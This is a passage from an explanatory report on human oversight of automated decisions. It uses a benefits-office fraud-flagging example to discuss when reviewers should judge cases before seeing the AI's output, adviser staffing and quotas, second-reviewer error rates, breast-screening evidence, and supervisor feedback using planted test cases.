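Doctors in a later trial were more willing to change their minds. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, either consulting it from the start or answering first. Doctors who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's advice and 82% afterwards. Those who began with the AI scored 85%, which was not significantly higher than 82% (difference 3.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7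 to 7.6). They did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9%. Among doctors who answered first, scores on those parts rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's advice and fell in 12.

The AI in that trial explained where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor and commented on both views, while the radiologists saw only flags and confidence scores. People may revise their answers more readily when they get a reason. But the AI alone scored higher than either group, and Everett and colleagues did not report results separately for right and wrong advice, so the trial can't show whether answering first protects people from a machine's mistakes.

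Whether help works better early or late may depend on how much time people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents about a polluted town and asked for a reasoned decision in 10 or 30 minutes. Participants could use an AI chatbot early, throughout, late or never. The table gives their average essay scores.

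| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Late | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Among people given 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot early or throughout did significantly better than those who had it late. With 30 minutes the pattern reversed, although no single difference between the groups was significant. People with 30 minutes and constant access also remembered less of the documents than those without the chatbot. A reviewer in that position would have less to tell a colleague she consulted. The chatbot answered questions and did not make decisions, so the result applies only indirectly to risk scores.

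A first judgement is also limited because confident reviewers may resist good advice as well as bad, and unsure reviewers may give up a correct first answer. The evidence is an exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which covered 206 answers from 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident they had been, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58), even after controlling for which answers were correct.

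These experiments don't justify making every reviewer judge every case first. Judging first makes most sense where the reviewer can decide from the file alone, has enough time, and would do more harm by following a wrong output than by rejecting a right one. The fraud office meets these conditions if reviewers have half an hour per file, but probably not if they have seven minutes. With seven minutes, it could ask for a first judgement on a few files a week, much as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests, and compare those judgements with the software's results. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) offers a way to do this by counting how often people switch to the machine's answer after disagreeing with it, with separate counts for right and wrong advice.

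If the office requires reviewers to make a first judgement, it should also require them to consult someone when that judgement conflicts with the output on a serious matter. Otherwise, they may keep their first answer without asking anyone, as the radiologists did. None of these studies tested such a rule.

### How quotas cancel help

A reviewer who must finish 60 cases in seven hours has seven minutes for each. A ten-minute consultation takes as long as nearly one and a half cases. If her quota stays the same, she has to spend less time on other claimants' cases or stop asking for help. This affects newcomers most, because they have the most questions. An adviser who must meet his own quota has the same problem, and will soon learn to discourage questions by looking busy.

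Robodebt's volume targets had a similar effect. Time pressure may also change how people use a machine's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases, and time pressure did not make it more frequent. But people under pressure gave the AI's output more weight, which could make errors worse when the AI was wrong. The study had few cases of automation bias, so it may have missed an effect on frequency.

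In its checklist, the EDPS asks whether operators have a maximum workload quota for each shift, but it gives no number. The word "maximum" is important because a maximum protects reviewers who take time to ask for help, whereas the minimum quotas many employers use penalise them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also gives no ideal time per case, because the time needed depends on the context. To use an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows a driver takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law.

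The checklist also covers whether operators are free of other tasks during oversight. An office can meet this condition by putting advisers on separate shifts with no cases of their own. It should count consultations as completed work, deducting them and any cool-down periods from the quota.

### How many advisers an office needs

Suppose the benefits office has 40 reviewers who each handle 60 cases in a seven-hour day, and 5% of cases need a ten-minute consultation. That makes 120 consultations a day, which take 20 hours of advisers' time. Three advisers working the same day have 21 hours between them, one more than the consultations take.

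They are not, because questions come in bunches. Erlang C, a standard formula for planning call centres, estimates how long people wait. It starts from the load, *a*, the average number of advisers needed at once: 1,200 minutes of advice over a 420-minute day gives *a* = 2.86. With *n* advisers,

mean wait in minutes = *P* × 10 ÷ (*n* − *a*)

where *P* is the chance that a reviewer finds every adviser busy. To find *P*, add up *a*ᵏ/*k*! for every *k* from 0 to *n* − 1 and call the sum *A*. Let *B* = (*a*ⁿ/*n*!) × *n*/(*n* − *a*). Then *P* = *B*/(*A* + *B*).

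| Advisers | Share of time spent advising | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 91% | about 64 minutes |
| 4 | 71% | 45% | about 4 minutes |
| 5 | 57% | 20% | about 1 minute |

Three advisers would have almost no spare time, so a queue that forms at ten o'clock may last all day. Adding a fourth cuts the mean wait by an hour, but about one question in twelve would still wait more than a quarter of an hour. With five advisers, fewer than one in a hundred would wait that long. The benefits office could manage with four, while a service with urgent deadlines might need five.

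The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Questions arrive independently and at the same average rate all day. A rush before the four o'clock payment run would lengthen the waits.
- Consultations vary widely around ten minutes, with many short ones and a few long ones. If each took exactly ten minutes, waits would be roughly half as long.
- Any adviser can answer any question, and they take questions in order. If only one of them understands protected addresses, those questions will wait longer.
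- Advisers are available for the full seven hours and do nothing else, so the office needs extra people to cover breaks, leave and illness.
- Nobody gives up. In practice some reviewers will, which shortens the queue and leaves doubtful cases without advice.
- The result is a long-run average. With three advisers, the queue would take far longer than a day to settle at that level, so the mean wait on a single day would usually be below 64 minutes.

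The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of cases need advice. If 6% do, the mean wait with four advisers triples to about 12 minutes. At 7.5%, four advisers can't keep up. The office can estimate the percentage in a trial before launch, but it should allow a margin, because reviewers who expect no answer don't ask and may start once somebody replies. A rule that sends disagreements to another person adds work too. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. The change halved the number of independent readings by radiologists, but 38% more cases needed arbitration.

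Reviewers also spend time on consultations. Each has an average of three a day, which take 30 minutes in total and leave 390 minutes for casework. At seven minutes a case, the daily quota must fall from 60 cases to about 55. To clear the same 2,400 cases a day, the office would need about 44 reviewers and four advisers, eight more people than the original 40. If reviewers can't put a case on hold and must sit through each wait, they lose another 12 minutes a day and the quota drops to 54.

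Splitting the 40 reviewers into four teams, each with its own adviser, would raise the mean wait from 4 minutes to 25 with the same number of advisers, because one adviser may have a queue while another has nothing to do. A night shift of ten reviewers with one adviser also has a mean wait of 25 minutes. A second adviser would cut that to under two minutes, though each would be advising for only about a third of the night. Sharing an advice line with another office would cost less, but it would work only if the advisers there know the same rules and are allowed to see the files.

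## Consulting colleagues on doubtful cases

Peer consultation improves a decision when the colleague adds something the reviewer lacks, such as a missing fact, a different reading of the file or experience of a similar case. The way the reviewer asks affects whether the colleague can do this. If she says, "This looks like fraud, doesn't it?", she has already suggested the answer. Her colleague's agreement may then not be an independent opinion, even though the file carries both names.

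### A procedure for two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers in the benefits office consider a claim that the software has marked as likely fraud. The address field is blank, and the claimant is not in the register of protected addresses.

1. Each reviewer reads the file alone and writes down a judgement, how sure she is, and the fact that matters most to it. If time allows, at least one of them does this before seeing the software's mark.
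2. They show each other their notes at the same moment and exchange reasons, with the less senior reviewer speaking first. Each names a fact that would change her mind. This often gives them something to check, such as whether a landlord can confirm where the claimant lives.
3. If they now agree, the reviewer responsible for the case signs the decision. If they still disagree after ten minutes, the case goes to a named person, or to a named deputy when that person is away.
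4. The named person reads both sets of reasons, decides before the payment run and writes down which fact settled the matter.
5. The office keeps the first judgements, the decision, the reasons and any dissent. When it learns how the case ended, somebody adds that to the record.

Keeping the first judgements matters because people revise their views after talking. If the office stored only the final decision, nearly every case would look unanimous. The EDPS checklist includes documenting how often operators agree and disagree, but those rates are of little use unless they are based on judgements made before the operators conferred. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, respondents to the Dutch consultation also suggested giving reviewers a way to record disagreement with the algorithm itself.

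The named person needs the authority to change the decision and should have no stake in the result. A manager with a target for money recovered from fraud would be a poor choice, however experienced.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of the software's errors and misses 40%. If a second reviewer is equally good and her misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4) get past both, so together they catch 84%.

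In practice their misses will usually be related. Both took the same training course and read the same file, and some errors are hard for anyone to see. If *m* is the share of errors each reviewer misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if both always miss the same errors), then

share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *r* = 0.5, both reviewers miss 28% (0.16 + 0.12), so together they catch 72%. The second reviewer adds 12 percentage points instead of 24, and with *r* = 1 she adds nothing.

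A second reviewer also raises more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly doubts 5% of correct outputs, independently of the other, then between them they doubt 9.75% of correct outputs (1 − 0.95²). Since most outputs are correct, these false alarms can easily outnumber the errors caught. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong, assuming that reviewers err independently and that the named person settles 90% of disagreements correctly.

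| Rule | Errors corrected | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Wrong outcomes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the software | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| One reviewer decides | 300 | 475 | 675 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 420 | 926 | 1,006 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 180 | 24 | 344 |
| Two reviewers, named person settles disagreements | 396 | 114 | 218 |

If either reviewer can override alone, the office gets twice as many wrong outcomes as it would by following the software. Requiring both to agree avoids most false alarms but leaves 320 errors uncorrected. The last rule does best, and it sends about 1,140 cases, or 11%, to the named person.

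These totals count every wrong outcome equally, which an office may not want to do. If stopping an honest claimant's money does far more harm than paying a dishonest one for another week, a single doubt could be enough to keep the payment going while the named person looks at the file, though it still shouldn't be enough to close the case.

The good result in the last row also depends on the two reviewers making their errors independently. If both their misses and their false doubts correlate at 0.5, the number of wrong outcomes roughly doubles, to about 450. The named person sees only the cases on which the reviewers disagree, so he never sees a case that both got wrong.

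Independence is also why combining many rough guesses can work well. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the median of nearly 800 guesses at the weight of an ox was within 1% of the true weight. The competitors had written their guesses on separate tickets. If they had called them out one after another, earlier guesses might have pulled later ones in the same direction, and their errors would not have cancelled out.

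### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening is a good place to test these ideas because two radiologists often read the same image and the programme later learns which women had cancer. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* describes an Australian programme in which two specialists read each mammogram independently and a third, highly experienced reader settles disagreements. The images of women who were called back are then compared with their pathology results at a weekly meeting.

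Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, report that double reading increases cancer detection by 6% to 15% over a single reader. They also reviewed two years of disagreements at one screening unit in Northern Ireland. The unit held consensus meetings to discuss 815 women on whom the readers disagreed, recalled 312 for more tests and found 40 cancers. If one reader's doubt had been enough for a recall, the unit would have recalled another 503 women.

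Some of those 503 may have had cancer. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two studies of interval cancers, which are discovered between screening rounds. Both studies found more of these cancers among women whose cases a consensus meeting had dismissed than among women whom both readers had cleared. One reader's doubt was therefore still informative after her colleagues had overruled it. A benefits office could apply this by taking a sample of the cases that the named person closed over somebody's objection and rechecking them some months later.

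The gain of 6% to 15% is much smaller than the 40% gain in the calculation above, where two independent reviewers went from 60% to 84%. If each radiologist caught 60% of cancers, the correlation between their misses would be roughly 0.63 to 0.85 under the formula. This is only an illustration, because radiologists may well catch more than 60%, which would leave less for a second reader to find. But an office that plans for the full benefit of independent review will probably get less than it expects.

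In newer research, AI replaces one of the two readers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a study of mammograms from 50,000 women at two centres in England's health service, in which 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. With AI as the second reader, the process was no worse than with two human readers, within a 5% margin, at finding cancers or clearing healthy women, and it took less work. The arbitrators rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but also some correct alerts in women whose cancers appeared later.

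The researchers think better explanations from the AI are one way to find more cancers earlier. Explanations probably matter between colleagues too, because a doubt recorded only as "I'm not happy with this one" is easy to overrule. The procedure should therefore ask for the fact behind the doubt. The study reused old images, so it can't show how readers would behave when a patient's treatment depended on their reading.

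### Choosing a form of consultation

The EDPS checklist includes a "4 eyes principle", under which more than one person independently oversees decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as disciplinary proceedings and the withdrawal of funds. The checklist allows lighter oversight where the risk is lower. The table compares four forms of consultation and gives rough times for a case that would take one reviewer seven minutes.

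| Form | Staff time | Suitable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Informal advice: the reviewer asks one colleague | 20 minutes for two people, only when she asks | Doubts about a fact or procedure |
| Mandatory second review: another reviewer judges every case of a certain type | 7 minutes per case, plus time for disagreements | Common decisions that can do serious harm |
| Team review: about five people discuss the case | 50 minutes if they talk for ten | Serious cases with facts spread over several records or professions |
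| Specialist panel: experts meet over a prepared file | Several hours | Rare cases with grave consequences, or a new question that will recur |

Informal advice takes little time because reviewers ask for it only when they feel doubt, so it misses cases where a reviewer has confidently accepted a wrong output. Mandatory review covers those cases but takes much longer. Reading all 10,000 outputs in the earlier example a second time takes about 1,170 hours, and the named person needs another 190 if each disagreement takes him ten minutes. Compared with a single reviewer, this prevents 457 wrong outcomes and takes about three extra hours for each one. If the reviewers' mistakes correlate at 0.5, it takes about five and a half hours for each one. An office might spend that long to stop a family losing a month's income, but not to stop a mistaken reminder letter.

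Managers should choose cases for second review based on how the decision affects the person. In the benefits office, the harmful decision is usually to let the fraud mark stand, so those cases most need a second look. Some managers will be tempted to check only overrides because there are fewer of them, but this would miss wrong outputs that the first reviewer accepted. It would also let reviewers avoid being checked by accepting every output.

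One item in the checklist carries a similar risk. The EDPS asks for a formal escalation mechanism, with a documented tie-breaker and recourse to senior management where necessary, to resolve disagreements between two overseers or "between a human and a high-confidence ADM system" (automated decision-making system). An office could read this as a requirement to escalate whenever a reviewer rejects a confident output. Reviewers would then need a meeting with management to reject an output they could accept with one click. A confidence score is only the system's estimate of its own reliability, and it can be high when the system is wrong. It would be better to let reviewers override outputs on their own authority and escalate when they are unsure, and to check a random sample of acceptances as closely as overrides.

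Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls team review "team-in-the-loop" and describes several arrangements. Reviewers may share a decision so that no one carries it alone. Subject experts may work with colleagues who understand the algorithm, which makes sense in fields such as medicine, where few people can master both. Different people may also check the algorithm's input data, its intermediate results and the final decision. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe oversight in which an operator monitors individual outputs and a domain expert handles the borderline ones.

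The last of the Dutch arrangements adds checks but no second opinions, because each reviewer checks a different part of the decision. If Anna checks the input and Ben checks the conclusion, only Ben has looked at the conclusion. An organisation that wants to meet the four-eyes principle this way would still need a second person to judge the decision as a whole.

### Groups that use an algorithm

Research on groups advised by AI is fairly recent. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals using AI to assess the risk that a defendant would reoffend. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) cites that work on fairness in group decisions and reports a much larger study of professionals, a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports to a child-protection service in the United States.

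Three or four teams met each weekday morning to decide which reported families an investigator should visit. Each team had about five members, including at least one supervisor. Typically one person looked up information, such as the family's earlier contact with the service, while another wrote the main points in a shared document. The team then discussed whether to investigate. For a random set of families, it could also consult an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Teams were free to ignore the score, and they looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

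Children in the group with the algorithm had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams' notes suggest that when they could see the score, they paid more attention to things it didn't capture, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. They didn't simply visit the families with the highest scores. Most of the gains came from complex reports, including those workers had been unsure about.

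Teams discussed every family in the trial, with or without the algorithm, so the 21% measures the effect of the algorithm and not of group discussion. Grimon and Mills think the group setting may have helped, and they found that the algorithm improved equity more in larger teams. But the service didn't assign workers to teams at random, so larger teams may have differed in other ways. The trial supports giving an experienced team a score and letting the team disagree with it. The trial doesn't show whether a team of five is worth the extra cost over a team of two.

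### What discussion can settle

The benefits office could write a rule requiring reviewers to reject the fraud mark if the register shows a protected address. This would settle most cases of blank addresses in a minute and treat claimants alike whoever opened the file. A claimant could also read the rule and argue that the office had broken it. Offices should use rules like this wherever reviewers repeatedly face the same question in the same form.

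The rule doesn't help with a woman who fled her home last week and hasn't registered yet. A colleague who knows the local shelter might point out that registration takes time and that the shelter can confirm she is there. Discussion can bring out a fact that nobody thought to put in the rule, or show that the rule's purpose covers a case its wording misses. It also helps when people interpret a word in a rule differently.

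In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026 police identified the user as the suspect in shootings that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two at the suspect's home and six at a school.

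OpenAI's written threshold for referring a user to the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, The Independent reported in *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. To apply it, people had to judge whether several days of violent scenarios amounted to a credible threat, and how soon an attack had to be to count as imminent. The company concluded that the suspect's account did not meet the threshold.

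Staff also discussed past cases to work out the threshold for reporting users to the police. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a later Wall Street Journal report, describes a meeting in summer 2025 of staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal. They reviewed about ten cases, including that of a student in Tennessee whom the company had reported to the police. Staff also debated the case of a teenager in Texas who had role-played a school shooting in detail. The company did not report the teenager. The investigators wanted far more referrals than the usual 15 to 30 a year. The lawyers argued for more privacy, and the company said that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

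Comparing real cases forces people to say which facts they think matter, which a debate about the word "credible" may not do. But the investigators and lawyers also disagreed about how much risk justifies intruding into someone's life, and more discussion of the ten cases would not have resolved that. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide, put the decision in writing and take responsibility for it.

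In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI now describes its criteria as flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. According to Mint, the company has said it would refer the Tumbler Ridge account if it appeared today.

Who made the original decision remains in dispute. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports complaints alleging that officials responsible for public relations overruled the investigators' recommendation. OpenAI calls this false and denies that public relations played any part. If a procedure named the decision-maker in advance and the reasons were recorded, a court or an auditor could check such claims without relying on people's memories.

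Nobody in the debate knew that the shootings would happen, although the refusal to report the Tumbler Ridge suspect looks plainly wrong in hindsight. The company hadn't reported the Texas teenager either, and staff knew of no violence by that teenager. Local police had already visited the Tumbler Ridge suspect's home several times and had temporarily removed guns, so it isn't clear that a report would have prevented the attack. Anyone who later reviews such a decision should judge the reasons for it by what people knew at the time.

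### Using past cases without turning them into rules

If the office keeps a record of the reasons for its decisions, a reviewer can look for a similar case before she asks anybody. A useful entry is short and gives the facts that mattered, the decision, the reasons, any dissent, and one fact that would have changed the result. It also gives the versions of the software and written rules that applied, because the same facts may lead to a different decision after either changes.

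Entries work best in contrasting pairs. In one case, the office rejected the fraud mark on a claimant with a blank address because a shelter confirmed that she lived there. In another, it kept the mark because the claimant had moved abroad and left the field empty. A reviewer with a third blank address can see from the pair that the decisions depended on whether someone reliable could confirm where the claimant lived, not on the empty field itself.

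Such cases can harden into rules without anybody intending it. A busy reviewer finds "blank address, mark rejected", does the same and adds her own case to the collection. After a year there may be ten entries that all rest on the first, and the eleventh reviewer sees what looks like settled practice. Several habits make this less likely:

- The reviewer looks for the closest case on each side and writes a sentence on how hers differs.
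- She may depart from a past case without permission, as long as she gives a reason.
- Entries that merely follow an earlier one link to it, so that readers don't count them as separate judgements.
- Each entry has an expiry date, and somebody rereads it when the outcome of the case becomes known.

If reviewers keep giving the same answer for the same reason, management should consider publishing it as a rule that allows exceptions. Claimants can then see and challenge the rule, which they can't do with a practice recorded only in an internal file.

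The collection also needs privacy safeguards. An entry about a woman in hiding, for example, shouldn't reveal her shelter to 40 reviewers and their successors. Removing her name isn't enough if the remaining details identify her, so the editor may have to change or leave out facts that played no part in the decision.

### Conformity, diffused responsibility and shared bias

People who confer may drop a correct view because everyone else seems sure. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this pressure to conform with panels of AI advisers on three tasks. Small panels improved people's accuracy compared with a single AI, but larger ones didn't improve it further. When the advisers largely agreed, participants relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure, while wide disagreement confused people.

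Reviewers may feel more pressure to agree with colleagues than with software, because they have to keep working with those colleagues. Under the procedure, reviewers therefore write down their judgements before discussing the case, and the junior reviewer speaks first. In a larger group, the chair can read out the written judgements without names and ask for the strongest argument against the majority view. A group of three is often enough. If everyone agreed from the start, a long discussion is more likely to increase their confidence than their accuracy.

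Sharing a decision can also leave nobody feeling responsible for it. Each reviewer may read less carefully because she expects the other to catch what she misses. If this lowers the share of errors each reviewer catches from 60% to 37%, two reviewers working independently will together catch about 60% (1 − 0.63²), the same as one careful reviewer working alone.

The remedy is to make one reviewer responsible for finishing the case and have each reviewer sign her own first judgement. An employer can then see who read the file and who only added a signature. This doesn't justify blaming an individual for a mistake caused by the software or the workload. Respondents to the Dutch consultation told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that a more explicit division of roles could help.

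Automation bias is harder to deal with in a group, because colleagues who have all seen the same red mark may be biased toward the same answer. Their agreement then looks like confirmation. Their shared bias raises the correlation in the two-reviewer formula and hides errors from the person who settles disagreements.

In the study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it couldn't influence their first readings. If either radiologist found the mammogram suspicious, or if the AI gave it the highest risk score, the case went to a meeting of both readers and a programme director, who could then see the AI's result. The AI could therefore flag a case that both radiologists had missed.

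A machine is most useful as a second opinion when it makes different mistakes from people. The Danish study *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* found that the AI tended to do worse on cancers that radiologists had detected at screening and better on those that emerged between screenings. Radiologists who look at the AI's answer first may lose some of that benefit, because their mistakes can start to resemble the AI's.

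The benefits office could copy the design for its most serious cases by hiding the fraud mark from the second reviewer until she has written her judgement. If files reach her only because they are marked, she will guess that the mark is there, so the office would have to mix in some unmarked files. One unmarked file for every marked one would double her work, so the office might use this only for decisions that stop a person's whole income.

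## Feedback from supervisors

People improve at a task when they soon find out how each attempt went, but reviewers seldom find out. A reviewer in the benefits office closes about 55 files a day, and hardly any come back to her desk. Her supervisor has to tell her how the rest turned out.

### Why reviewers learn little from experience

Many outcomes arrive too late for a reviewer to learn from them. If a fraud investigation takes a year, she will have closed about 12,000 other files by the time it ends and probably won't remember why she doubted this one.

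Other outcomes never arrive, because choosing one option removes the chance to see where the other would have led. When a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the benefits office it looks like this:

| Decision | What the reviewer hears if she was right | What she hears if she was wrong |
|---|---|---|
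| She lets the fraud mark stand and the payment stops | Usually nothing | Nothing, unless the claimant appeals |
| She rejects the mark and the payment continues | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone investigates later |

A reviewer who gets no feedback may well conclude that she is good at the job. Her decisions can also change the outcomes she would use to judge them. If a screener sends a caseworker to a family and the children do well, she cannot tell from that alone whether the visit helped or was unnecessary.

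When people don't know how accurate software is, they judge it by other signs. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback Is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people in this position relied on a model more when it agreed with them on questions they felt sure about. A reviewer who judges software this way will come to trust it when it makes the same mistakes she does.

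### Finding out which decisions were right

A supervisor can ask an expert to decide some closed files again. The expert should not see the first decision or the fraud mark, since both would influence the result. The EDPS suggests in its checklist that organisations sample their decision logs at a fixed rate, such as 10%, and include both positive and negative outcomes. For the benefits office, a 10% sample would mean rechecking 240 files a day, which would take 28 hours, or four full-time experts. A 1% sample would take less than three hours a day and give each reviewer about a dozen rechecked files a month.

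The expert's answer is only another opinion. An expert trained in the same office may make the same mistake as the reviewer. When the two disagree, the rule itself may be unclear. A second expert can look at the disagreements before anyone tells the reviewer she was wrong.

Appeals often contain facts that were missing from the file, such as a letter from a shelter. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants organisations to count complaints, objections and requests for human intervention, and to follow them up. But the people who appeal don't represent everyone whom a decision has wronged. Suppose two reviewers in different districts each wrongly stop 20 payments. Ten claimants appeal in the first district, which has a free legal advice centre, and only two appeal in the second. Judged by appeals alone, the first reviewer looks five times worse. Appeals also never reveal a fraudulent claim that a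 reviewer approved, because that claimant has no reason to appeal.

Some systems hardly allow appeals. When Poland introduced its profiling of job seekers, the law gave them no right to challenge the computer's decision or demand human intervention, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Many still complained under general administrative law, but an employment office could not have assumed that those who didn't complain were satisfied.

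Later outcomes, such as a proven fraud or an injury to a child, most closely reflect what the organisation is trying to prevent, but they emerge slowly, are incomplete and depend partly on luck. An office can fill some of the gaps by following up a random sample of cases, for example by ringing 50 claimants whose payments it stopped. Checking people it cleared is harder to justify, because an investigation can seriously affect an innocent person.

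An organisation can avoid this wait by putting test cases in the queue. These are files with a known right answer, used to see whether the reviewer catches an automated error. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compares the method to mystery shopping. The EDPS includes such tests in the checklist as regular "anomaly injections", but they must not affect any individual or make operators perform worse. The organisation should record how accurately and quickly operators respond in each exercise.

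To make a test case, the benefits office could take a closed file whose answer nobody disputes, change the personal details and attach a false fraud mark. It would have to keep the file out of the payment run. If the reviewer is likely to ring the claimant, somebody has to answer the phone, playing the claimant. Some test files should carry correct marks, or a reviewer who rejects every mark will get a perfect score. The office should tell reviewers in advance that it uses tests, and reveal each one soon after the decision, while they still remember their reasons.

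Tests cover only the errors that somebody thought of, and only questions with a clear answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that a system can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so a test of whether people notice unfair outputs may have no agreed answers. They still favour some testing, because a checklist can make oversight look adequate without showing that anyone detects errors. Running such tests well takes expertise in psychology and research methods, and results from one setting may not apply in another. A small office may do better to prepare ten test files carefully than to rush a hundred.

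No office needs all four sources for every decision. Test cases suit errors with a clear answer, such as the misplaced comma, while expert re-review suits files that call for judgement. Appeals and later outcomes can reveal kinds of error the office had not thought to look for.

### What 20 test cases can show

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 false marks. Her catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that she corrects, is 70% on these files. Her supervisor wants to know how well she would do on all such files, and 20 of them give only a rough idea. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of long-run rates that fit the result:

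(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* at 0.7, *n* at 20, and *z* at 1.96 for 95% confidence, the middle of the range is 0.668 and the margin is 0.187, so the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. She may be missing anywhere from about one in seven to about half of all false marks.

A range this wide makes rankings useless. If all 44 reviewers in the office had a true catch rate of exactly 70%, one or two would score 18 or better by chance alone, and about two would score 10 or worse. In that case, a manager who rewarded the top scorers and warned the bottom ones would be responding to luck.

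More tests would help, but they take a long time to collect. If one file in a hundred contains a false mark planted as a test, a reviewer sees 20 of them in about seven weeks. The office would need about 290 tests of each reviewer to have an 80% chance of telling one who catches 70% of false marks from one who catches 80%. That would take more than two years, and the office would probably have changed the software by then.

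The supervisor can still use the 20 files. He can discuss with the reviewer the six she missed. If five of them involved claimants who had moved house, that pattern is worth her attention whatever her true catch rate is. He can also combine results across the team. With 880 answers from 44 reviewers and a 70% catch rate, the interval narrows to about 67% to 73%, provided the reviewers received different test files. If all 44 saw the same 20, the result would depend heavily on how hard those files were.

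### Why an override rate is not enough

Many managers will prefer to count overrides, because the software already records them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this a simple method and a starting point for further investigation. It can't be more than a starting point, because the same count can come from very different work. Suppose Eva and Mia each review 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong.

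| | Eva | Mia |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 10 of 950 | 45 of 950 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 90 |

Eva removes most of the software's errors, while Mia leaves claimants worse off than if nobody had checked. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate (the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes), then

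override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Even a manager who knows the software's error rate, *e*, has one equation with two unknowns. The override rate also changes when the software is updated. If an update cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, Eva's override rate falls to about 2.6% even though she works exactly as before. A supervisor who then tells her to "engage more" would be asking her to change correct outputs.

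The EDPS lists error detection rate and override frequency as possible performance indicators for oversight. If managers see only override frequency, reviewers will soon learn what rate they prefer.

### A feedback session

If a supervisor in the benefits office meets each reviewer for 45 minutes a month, each meeting takes as long as reviewing six files. The reviewer's quota should fall by six files that day.

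1. **Choose the files.** The supervisor draws two marks that she let stand and two that she rejected, at random within each group. He adds a test case, and she brings one file that bothered her. If he drew everything from one pile, about 19 files in 20 would be acceptances. If he used only appeals, she would hear about nothing but failures.
2. **Hear her reasoning first.** She explains each decision from the notes she made at the time. The supervisor doesn't yet say what he thinks or how the case ended, because once people know an outcome they tend to believe that they saw it coming.
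3. **Separate the decision from the outcome.** He then tells her what the office has learned, and they judge the decision by what she knew or could have found out. Suppose she cleared a claimant after a landlord confirmed the address, and the landlord later proved to be an accomplice. Her decision was sound, and the outcome was bad. If she cleared another claimant because his letter was polite, and he was honest, she was lucky and should hear that too.
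4. **Agree on one change.** It should be something she can do next week, such as comparing a suspicious payment with the previous three before she looks at the mark. "Be more critical" gives her nothing to do.
5. **Pass on faults in the system.** If she missed an error because the screen hid the payment history, no advice to her will fix it. The supervisor sends the fault to the person who can repair the screen, with a date for a reply, and tells her what came of it.

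The supervisor and reviewer begin their next meeting by discussing the change they agreed on. If the reviewer tried it and it didn't help, the supervisor's advice may have been wrong.

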